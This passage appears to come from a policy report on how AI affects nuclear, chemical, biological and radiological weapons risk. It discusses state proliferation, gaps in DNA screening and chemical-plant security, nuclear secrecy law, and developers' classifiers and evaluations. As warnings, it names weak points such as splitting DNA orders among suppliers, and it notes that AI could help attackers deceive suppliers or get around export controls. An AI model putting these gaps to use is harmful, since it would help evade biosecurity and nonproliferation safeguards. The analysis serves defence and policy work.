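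Pakistan did better. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had worked in the Dutch enrichment industry and took home the technology of the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium. His network later sold the technology to other governments, and Wood and colleagues trace its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without coming close to a bomb. Libya's programme had the same supplier as more successful ones, so equipment alone can't explain the difference.

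Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist and former State Department adviser, thinks governments rely too much on denying access to technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The technology has changed little since the 1960s, while ordinary industrial countries have become more capable. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) shows that US officials foresaw secret enrichment plants more than fifty years earlier.

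Kemp says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that running a research and development programme remains difficult. He thinks political, bureaucratic and cultural problems held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Most countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, both developed centrifuges but went no further. Kemp would therefore put more effort into addressing the security fears and desire for status that lead governments to want nuclear weapons.

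The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* gives a different account of the countries that caused most concern. It says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and depended on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. If so, export controls could target purchases that these countries needed.

The two accounts may disagree less than they seem to. Several of Kemp's independent developers were advanced industrial countries, while the presentation is about countries with weaker industries. A government may also buy abroad because it is quicker, even if it could eventually manage alone. In that case export controls delay it without stopping it. Kemp grants that technology barriers can make a badly run programme's problems worse.

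### What a government could gain from AI

Kemp's view and MacKenzie and Spinardi's both suggest that AI would add less than people might fear, but for opposite reasons. If Kemp is right that most states can already build what they need, the outcome depends on whether they decide to, and better technical advice changes little. If the obstacle is unwritten skill, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argue, a model trained mostly on written material may not be able to supply it. The laboratory trials in biology, in which AI gave novices little help, also suggest that it would add little. But a government's engineers are not novices and might get more out of the same advice.

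That leaves two kinds of government that could gain a lot. The first resembles Libya in having money and equipment but too few capable engineers. Allison and Herzog think models could make up for some of the missing expertise by guiding less experienced staff. The second already has the staff and wants to save time on engineering, finding suppliers or hiding its work.

The longer a secret programme runs, the more likely it is to be discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of discovery is 15 per cent a year. A ten-year programme then has about a 20 per cent chance of staying hidden to the end (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). If AI shortened the work to six years, that chance would rise to about 38 per cent (0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38), even if the model gave no help with concealment. Other countries would also have less time for diplomacy or sanctions after a discovery.

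Allison and Herzog built a more elaborate model of this contest. They give a score *P* to the tools that help a government build a bomb unnoticed, including AI and 3D printing, and a score *D* to the tools that help others find out, such as satellites and inspections. The hidden programme's advantage is *P* − *D*, which they set at 20 − 50 = −30 for 2025. In the model, the chance of detection falls very steeply as this advantage rises, from about 98 per cent when the detectors are ten points ahead to about 12 per cent when the hidden programme is ten points ahead.

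They assume that governments begin 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. *R* is the expected number of attempts that escape detection over a decade, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*R*). The table shows that chance for three rates of progress in *P*.

| Initial doubling time of the tools that help a secret programme | Ordinary improvements in detection | Large early investment in detection | Ordinary improvements, and more governments try once they have a clear advantage |
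|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% |
| About 2 years | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% |

Better detection removes nearly all the risk in the slowest case but hardly helps in the fastest, unless other governments would otherwise join in. Even then, the risk is still 59 per cent. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI improves that quickly, governments would do better to restrict the models themselves and reduce other countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

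The result in the fastest case depends almost entirely on its assumptions. *P* overtakes *D* after about a year, and after that nine in ten attempts escape detection. At 0.05 attempts a year, that means about 0.4 undetected attempts over the remaining nine years, which gives the 33 per cent in the table. The seven-month figure is based on how fast some AI abilities have been growing, and nobody has shown that the ability to hide an enrichment plant grows at the same rate.

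Allison and Herzog also model the material barrier oddly. They cap *P* at 120 to represent physical limits, since advice can't make a plant run faster than its machines allow. But *D* never rises above 82 in any scenario, so the cap never stops *P* from exceeding *D*. Someone who thinks material is the decisive barrier would set the cap much lower and get much smaller numbers. Allison and Herzog say they mean the model as a way to organise the problem, and it is useful for that because it shows that the answer depends on whether AI helps to hide plants faster than it helps to find them.

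AI may well also help those trying to detect nuclear weapons programs. Analysts already use it to search satellite images and to look for suspicious purchases in trade data. Allison and Herzog expect companies that sell AI to improve their tools faster than governments and international bodies adopt them. That seems plausible for the IAEA, which needs its members' agreement for much of what it does, but less so for a large intelligence agency.

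Another researcher, Montgomery, doubts that struggling nuclear programmes would make good use of AI. Allison and Herzog summarise the argument as being that earlier technologies were slow to help such programmes because they were complex, required tacit knowledge and ended up in weak institutions. They answer that AI is already in everyday use, so governments will have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because the racers already had the hands-on skill the army needed, while someone who is good at using a chatbot would still have to learn to run an enrichment plant.

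### What this changes for AI safeguards

If governments are the main users to worry about, nuclear precautions need a different emphasis from biological ones. An AI model's refusal to answer matters most when the person asking lacks only knowledge. A novice who asks about nuclear weapons usually lacks fissile material too, so refusing prevents little.

Developers still have a reason to block help with weapon design. If a group stole enough fissile material, a lack of expertise could be its main remaining obstacle. Robert Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, later said that a terrorist group could build a weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". Refusing requests for weapon designs also does little harm, since few people need them for their work. Refusing general questions about reactors or radiation would be much harder to justify.

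Refusals are a poor defence against a government programme, because its engineers would have many ordinary questions about machinery, software and suppliers that a classifier built to detect weapons talk would not block. A user's identity may therefore reveal more than their questions, so it is important to vet customers and watch for patterns across accounts. Governments can hide behind front companies, as Khan's customers and suppliers did, and a developer would often need help from intelligence agencies to recognise them. Anthropic's former threshold for models that could help state programmes at least gave the company a formal reason to look for such users.

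More than 100 experts from AI companies, governments, national laboratories and universities met in California in April 2026 to discuss nuclear and biological risks from AI. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, argue for a standing forum of this kind. They write that AI companies may be the first to notice that a model can do something new, but that weapons experts are needed to judge whether it creates a real danger.

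A government could also steal the model's weights and run its own copy, free of refusals and monitoring. OpenAI encrypts its weights, monitors them continuously and uses controls such as requiring several people to approve access. If the threat is a foreign intelligence service, those measures have to withstand the most capable thieves. Google's recommended standard, designed around insiders and non-state attackers, may be adequate for biological terrorism but is probably too weak for nuclear proliferation. The Soviet experience with Fuchs suggests that stolen knowledge wouldn't replace years of industrial work, although a model, unlike Fuchs's documents, can answer follow-up questions.

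A government doesn't need to steal an open-weight model, because its developer publishes it for anyone to download. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, point out that people can run the Chinese model DeepSeek on their own hardware and alter its parameters for a particular task. Allison and Herzog want the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on export controls, to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for nuclear proliferation. Kemp's doubts about controlling centrifuges apply even more to these models, because a file is far easier to copy than a machine. Controls would have to work before publication, since no developer can recall the copies afterwards. Without such controls, a refusal by OpenAI or Anthropic delays a government only until an open model can do the same job.

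## Defences outside AI in each domain

An AI's refusal to help a novice design a nuclear weapon prevents little, because the novice has no fissile material. This suggests that AI safeguards matter most for weapons against which other defences are weak. Inspectors, licences, disease surveillance and hospitals reduce the danger from chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but by very different amounts.

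### Why the remaining steps matter

Suppose an attack needs several independent steps and an AI safeguard affects only the step of working out what to do. The attack's chance of success is *a* × *r*, where *a* is the chance of success at that step and *r* is the chance of getting through all the others. A safeguard that halves *a* always halves the attack's chance of success, but the number of attacks it prevents also depends on *r*, as these invented numbers show.

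| | Weak outside defences | Strong outside defences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working out what to do (*a*) | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of getting through the other steps (*r*) | 25% | 0.5% |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts, no AI safeguard | 50 | 1 |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts, *a* halved | 25 | 0.5 |
| Attacks prevented | 25 | 0.5 |

The safeguard prevents fifty times as many attacks where outside defences are weak as where they are strong. But if each attack in the well-defended domain killed fifty times as many people, the safeguard would save the same number of lives in both cases. A comparison of the domains therefore needs an estimate of severity as well as of outside defences.

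The safeguard also has to change *a* substantially. Aum's chemist learned most of what he needed from published papers, so a chatbot's refusal would hardly have lowered his chances, even if the remaining steps had been easy.

### Treaties and inspectors

Chemical weapons have the strongest treaty of the three. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member countries, which must declare any stockpiles and many of their chemical plants, and the OPCW sends inspectors to check. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023 (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024, *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*). Syria joined the treaty weeks after the Ghouta attack, but OPCW investigators later found its air force responsible for chemical attacks after it joined. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's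 first 25 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention helps against small groups indirectly, because it leaves fewer stockpiles to steal from and requires members to make private production of chemical weapons a crime. Japan had no such law when Aum Shinrikyo started making sarin. Inspectors from the OPCW, which implements the convention, don't look for small groups making weapons in rented buildings.

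The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. *BWC Article X* (2025) describes a similar gap in the treaty's rules on sharing biology for peaceful purposes, where each country decides for itself what compliance means because there is no protocol or institutional support. A working group has spent four years on ways to strengthen the treaty, and compliance and verification are among its seven topics, NTI reports. Its August 2026 session ended with a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The next session runs from 7 to 11 December, and a review conference follows in 2027, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The United States has proposed using AI to help verify compliance with the treaty, but when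 it presented the idea to members in December 2025, CBW Events noted that many aspects were unresolved.

Even good inspections would restrain governments more than individuals, because a small biological laboratory can look like any other. The lack of an inspectorate for biological weapons is therefore a better reason for AI safeguards against state programmes than for safeguards against the novices developers mostly worry about.

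Governments rely on an IAEA code of conduct to keep radioactive sources secure, but the code isn't legally binding. No international inspectorate checks whether hospitals secure their radiotherapy machines.

### Chemicals in factories

Governments restrict the most dangerous chemicals and many of the ingredients for making them, but the lists can't cover everything because some ingredients have ordinary industrial uses and others are too new to be listed. Chaudhry and Klein note that most of the new molecules from Urbina's drug-design experiment, and the key ingredients for them, were not on any government watch list.

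The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme protected hazardous chemicals at American plants from 2007 to 2023. It covered about 300 chemicals, and officials classed about 3,200 sites as high-risk, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. Those sites had to adopt security plans. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023.

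The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can no longer inspect plants under it or make them report their chemicals. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* encourages companies to keep up their security voluntarily.

The programme had not returned by September 2026, when GAO, Congress's auditor, published *Chemical Security* (2026). More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of an American site that uses high-risk chemicals. Officials and companies told GAO that the worst loss was the ability to check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private firms can't do themselves. CISA's chemical security staff also fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and the agency reduced or ended services, including most on-site assessments. GAO recommended a voluntary system for checking staff. The Department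 of Homeland Security disagreed, although CISA had said in May that it was exploring whether its existing powers would allow one.

The department estimates that the harm from an attack using these chemicals could range from deaths inside the plant to an impact equal to that of a nuclear explosion. The upper estimate far exceeds any chemical disaster on record, but a release from a factory in Bhopal killed thousands.

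Developers who want to compensate for the lapse should look for requests about sabotaging chemical sites or stealing from them. The lapse doesn't strengthen the case for every chemical safeguard on an AI model. Refusing to explain nerve agents, for example, doesn't replace the lost checks on chemical plants.

### DNA from suppliers

Biologists can send a digital DNA sequence to a company that makes the physical DNA. The company can check the sequence against known dangers and verify the customer's identity. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this screening as the main point at which someone can stop a digital design from becoming physical genetic material. In 2006 journalists bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted them properly. Leading companies then agreed on common checks, but these remained largely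 voluntary for years.

A 2024 federal framework told researchers with government money to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, and the White House issued it 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. It will come fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main rules:

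- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, where the government previously relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.
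- Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy doesn't cover companies and laboratories that receive no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that sell only to buyers without federal money have little reason to pay for screening.

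*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* report, says that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about attackers who split an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, and that biologists can alter DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford called compulsory checks real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part.

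Congress could extend screening to everyone. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that a House bill followed on 31 August and is still in committee. Researchers and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Both bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and NTI hopes the next Congress will enact a combined version.

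Other governments are at different stages, as Mehta and Hopkins's survey shows.

| Place | Status of DNA screening rules | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued November 2026, fully in force October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
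| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Stalled bill | Private companies, if it passes |
| China | No national policy | Nobody, though some large suppliers follow the industry's standard |

An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. American rules might have more effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. They also estimate that rules for the whole US market could reduce risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. The November policy covers only part of that market.

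Even if the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio meets its 2030 targets, dangerous orders could still get through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the targets as more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening orders and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who approached three at random would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that didn't (1 − 0.72³ ≈ 0.63). This assumes that nobody acts on the first refusal. If a refused order promptly leads to an investigation, the buyer may never reach the third supplier, so the new duty to report suspicious orders could matter as much as screening.

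### Radioactive sources

Hospitals, factories and oil companies use radioactive sources, and governments control these sources mainly through licences. The IAEA ranks sources by how badly they could injure someone, and regulators usually demand the tightest security for the most dangerous ones. But in 2022 GAO reported that its investigators had used forged licences to buy radioactive material from two suppliers, then refused delivery.

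Replacing a source with a machine that doesn't need radioactive material avoids the problem altogether. Many hospitals, for example, treat blood for transfusion with radiation from caesium chloride, the material that contaminated Goiânia, but X-ray machines can do the same job. In 2018 Congress set a goal of ending this use of caesium chloride by the end of 2027, and a federal programme helps hospitals pay for the change. Participation is voluntary. Replacement has a lasting advantage over guards and licences because a source that has left the hospital needs no further protection there. (Someone still has to dispose of it safely, as the abandoned clinic in Goiânia failed to do.)

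Radioactive sources still go missing fairly often, and more than half of the thefts reported to the IAEA happened during transport. Few of the recorded incidents have a known link to malicious use, so they are better evidence of weak control than of terrorist interest.

### Noticing an attack in preparation

Instruments can detect the radiation from a missing radioactive source. In January 2023 a capsule smaller than a coin fell from a truck in Western Australia, somewhere along a route of about 1,400 kilometres. Searchers found it within a week of the public alert, using detectors on a moving vehicle. A deliberately hidden source would be harder to find, but biologists have no similar instrument for finding a dangerous virus in a closed freezer.

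Fumes, unusual purchases and sick workers can reveal chemical weapons work. Aum Shinrikyo left several of these clues, but the police acted too late to prevent its attack on the Tokyo subway. Detection depends on both how many clues there are and whether the authorities follow them up.

AI companies can now provide some of the clues themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published examples of people trying to misuse its models, including several cases of biological research with possible harmful uses. According to NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the company disrupted the activity in each case and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. These cases show that a developer can catch some suspicious users, but not how many it missed. They also show an advantage of monitoring over refusal alone, which doesn't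 alert anyone who could investigate.

### After an attack

Antidotes to nerve agents exist, but they have to reach victims very quickly, and in Ghouta many of the dead never reached a clinic. People near a dirty bomb usually have longer to get away.

A biological attack leaves more time to respond because symptoms take days to appear and an epidemic takes weeks or months to grow. Antibiotics can save people exposed to anthrax if doctors realise what has happened. Early detection is especially valuable for a contagious disease because, if cases double with each generation of infection, acting two generations sooner means facing a quarter as many. Vaccines can also arrive while most people are still uninfected. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, though millions of people died both before and after the approvals.

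Governments have not fully fixed the weaknesses that COVID-19 exposed. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat the pandemic as a stress test that existing disease-monitoring systems failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) goes further, calling US biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reports that countries were still negotiating in September 2026 over how to share pathogen samples and the benefits of research on them. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural pandemics too.

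Defences outside AI that could prevent an attack are weakest in biology, and prevention is also the stage at which a safeguard on an AI model would help. This is a reason to put biological risk first, separate from its severity. By the same reasoning, radiological weapons deserve a higher priority than their low death toll suggests, because radioactive sources are poorly controlled in many places. Chemical weapons deserve a middling priority, or a higher one in countries where security at chemical plants has lapsed.

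### Relying on defences that may fail

A developer that relaxes its safeguards because a control exists elsewhere relies on that control lasting. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) ended after 16 years despite near-unanimous support in the House. The new DNA policy is an executive measure that a later president can change, and NIST's duties under it depend on funding.

Even a small chance of a lapse can greatly increase an attacker's average chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting through the outside defences when a control is working and a 20 per cent chance when it isn't. If the control isn't working a tenth of the time, the average chance is 2.9 per cent (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%), almost three times what the developer would assume by considering only the times when it works. Developers can tighten a model's safeguards after a lapse, but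 not those of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The multiplication at the start is also valid only if success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. Real attackers differ in skill, money and discipline, so a group that does well at one step will often do well at others. In a hypothetical example, ten groups each face three steps. One group has an 80 per cent chance of success at each step, and the other nine have 5 per cent. The average chance at each step is 12.5 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives an overall success rate of about 0.2 per cent. The true average is about 5 per cent, some 26 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the one capable group.

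This makes defences outside AI look stronger than they are against the most dangerous attackers. It also weakens the case for safeguards aimed only at novices, unless AI can make many novices roughly as capable as those attackers.

AI might help attackers get past these defences by assisting with several steps at once. Chaudhry and Klein warn that language models could help attackers deceive suppliers and hire people for separate tasks, besides explaining the science. They also cite an MIT exercise in which students without technical backgrounds used chatbots for an hour, and the answers included the names of DNA companies unlikely to screen orders. Hersman and Nelson think AI could help people get around export controls and hide their activities. These are mostly warnings, and the MIT exercise didn't test whether the students could have obtained anything.

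If a model doubled an attacker's chances at each of three steps, the overall chance would rise eightfold. A safeguard that blocked help with only the scientific step would leave a fourfold increase. Controls that depend on paperwork, such as licences and customer checks, are probably more exposed to AI help than physical barriers are, because a model can write a convincing letter. Developers therefore have reason to watch for deception and suspicious purchasing as well as dangerous science.

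Developers also can't easily tell how well the outside defences work. Governments keep much of their intelligence about attackers secret. Sentinel Bio wants some uncertainty about which DNA suppliers might let a dangerous order through, so that attackers can't pick them out, but this also makes it harder for developers to estimate *r*. A developer whose model is available in many countries has to consider the weakest controls among them, because a user in a country without DNA screening gets the same answers as one in California.

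A developer can use public evidence, such as GAO's audits and NIST's future tests of screening systems, to decide where to concentrate its effort. That evidence can show that a control has lapsed, as CFATS has, but it is much less useful for showing that a control works well enough to justify a weaker safeguard.

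## Nuclear secrecy law and AI safeguards

United States law keeps much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons secret, whereas the Government Accountability Office can publish an audit of security at chemical plants. The law may already forbid the most dangerous answers an AI model could give about nuclear weapons. It also makes it hard for a company to find out whether its model can give such answers.

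### Information that is secret from the start

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, which continued the secrecy of the wartime Manhattan Project, and replaced it in 1954. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data. The definition, which federal judge Robert Warren quotes in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, fissile material), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

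Under the "born secret" doctrine, Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, whether that person works in a weapons laboratory or is an undergraduate working alone, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?*. Other government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, and officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

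The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the country or give a foreign nation an advantage. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break this rule.

No such doctrine exists for biology or chemistry. The government can classify its own research, and export rules cover some technical information, but a university biologist who discovers something dangerous can usually publish it. In 2011 a federal advisory board asked two research teams to leave details out of papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. The board had no power to compel them and later changed its advice, and journals published both papers in 2012. In biology, an AI developer's safeguards may therefore be the only thing that stops a model from explaining what it has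 learned from the open literature.

The Federation of American Scientists anticipated this difference long before chatbots. During the *Progressive* case, it suggested to Warren that recombinant DNA, then a new technology, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* sent the Department of Energy a draft article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued nine days after receiving the draft.

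Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government answered that this made no difference. In a brief that the New York Law Journal quoted at the time, it argued that Restricted Data stays secret even if it is an author's "original work product", and that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before.

Warren issued a preliminary injunction, by his account the first of its kind against a publication in American history. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one faster. AI might pose a similar danger if used by a government with a weapons programme.

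Warren decided the case largely by comparing the costs of being wrong. A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The case for unequal evidence in AI policy likewise holds that a large enough loss justifies acting on a small probability. Warren's ruling also shows how far that argument can go, since he was willing to restrain a magazine over an article that he thought was probably not a usable guide.

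The injunction did not last. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read. After a newspaper printed another letter that revealed the secret, the government dropped the case. The appeals court vacated the injunction, and the article came out in November 1979.

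No higher court therefore decided whether the born-secret doctrine can bind private authors who have never seen a classified document. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs, but neither is known to have relied on Morland's article. That is weak evidence that the article did little harm, because a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to disclose its sources.

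### When a model works out a secret

An AI model could do much of what Morland did. Warren emphasised that Morland needed enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and make good guesses. Novices lack these skills, but a model can supply some of them. If the government's theory is right, an answer that a model assembles entirely from public sources could be Restricted Data.

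People have also used public sources to produce nuclear weapon designs that the government then classified. The Nth Country physicists did this, and Zhang and Henderson cite another case, that of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a bomb on paper in 1976.

It is much less clear who would be liable for a model's answer. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would treat the answer as an unlawful communication of Restricted Data, and they focus mainly on the developer. A developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from AI might struggle to deny that it had "reason to believe" an answer could do harm. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren seemed to assume the magazine had the required state of mind once the government had shown that the information was dangerous.

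The comparison is weak, though, because the editors of *The Progressive* had the exact text in front of them and officials had told them that it contained Restricted Data. A developer doesn't normally know what its model will say in any one of millions of conversations. The precedent fits better if officials have warned a company about a particular model and the company releases it anyway. If a company's general warnings about risk counted against it, its lawyers would have a reason to discourage them, which would be bad for safety.

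A user who asks for nuclear secrets in order to harm the United States is an easier case, because the Act also covers people who receive Restricted Data with that intent. But an American court will probably never try an engineer in a foreign weapons programme.

The legal position may also depend on how the developer releases the model. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone can extract a nuclear secret from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might be born secret from the moment training put the information there, so a company could own a classified file without knowing it. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret.

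Developers might defend themselves by invoking the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write, but not the model's weights. They note that courts presume a ban on publishing research to be unconstitutional, but they expect courts to allow a licensing system for releasing models if it has proper procedures. To justify a publication ban, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Warren thought it had done so in 1979, but other judges might be harder to convince, especially about information that a commercial chatbot can derive on its own.

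| Question | View in the legal scholarship | What courts have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act bind private authors who use only public sources? | Yes, under the born-secret doctrine (Zhang and Henderson) | One district judge accepted it; the appeals court vacated his injunction after the government gave up |
| Is a model's answer a communication by its developer? | A court might well treat it as one (Zhang and Henderson) | Nothing |
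| Can model weights be Restricted Data? | Possibly, if people can extract the secret from them (Zhang and Henderson) | Nothing |
| Does the First Amendment protect models? | Probably the text people write with them, but not the weights (Mark and Scher) | Nothing binding; earlier cases on computer code left the matter unsettled |
| Does the Act override state AI laws on nuclear risk? | Possibly (Zhang and Henderson) | Nothing |

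Zhang and Henderson based their point about state laws on SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework seems less likely to conflict with federal secrecy law.

A developer also can't easily check whether its model has worked out a secret, because the physicists who would know can't tell the company whether an answer is right. The obvious way to check is to send the answer to the Department of Energy, as *The Progressive* did.

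### Testing with and without secrets

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model shows how much a company can test on its own. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects held 42 conversations with a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. They rated how much each conversation would help someone make a weapon. The final ratings were "low" for 32 conversations and "medium" for 10. Reviewers had first rated four conversations "high", but other experts lowered those ratings. OpenAI also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and a separate set about expert and hands-on knowledge.

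OpenAI concluded that the released version, which refused every "medium" and "high" prompt, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which it acknowledged limited its ability to assess some steps. It said a full evaluation would require the Department of Energy. The four lowered ratings also suggest that experts disagreed even about material they could discuss openly, and they had no secret design to check their judgements against.

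OpenAI's 2026 legal framework lists "legal controls around information and equipment" among the obstacles to a full study of nuclear weapons development. So secrecy law restricts OpenAI's nuclear tests and is also part of its reason for not setting a threshold.

Anthropic went to the government to test whether its model would share sensitive nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of an advanced commercial model in a top-secret environment. In October 2024 President Biden directed the Energy Department to develop the ability to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, using Restricted Data where necessary.

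After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon, written at a level of secrecy that allowed the company's staff to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. Because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data, they tested the classifier on invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300.

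Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful (1 − 0.052 × 0.73 ≈ 0.962). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

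Real users ask far more harmless questions than harmful ones, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 10 of 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about nine of the dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic used the classifier on a share of real traffic, it found false alarms, including conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, cleared those. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

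These scores measure how well the classifier recognises worrying conversations, not whether Claude could help someone build a bomb. Anthropic published the scores but did not include any results in its announcement from the year of secret testing that came first.

### A partnership that depends on politics

Anthropic planned to share its method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and later said it hoped to expand its work with the Department of Energy. In early 2026 it fell out with the Pentagon because it would not drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the NNSA then said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of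 the company's technology.

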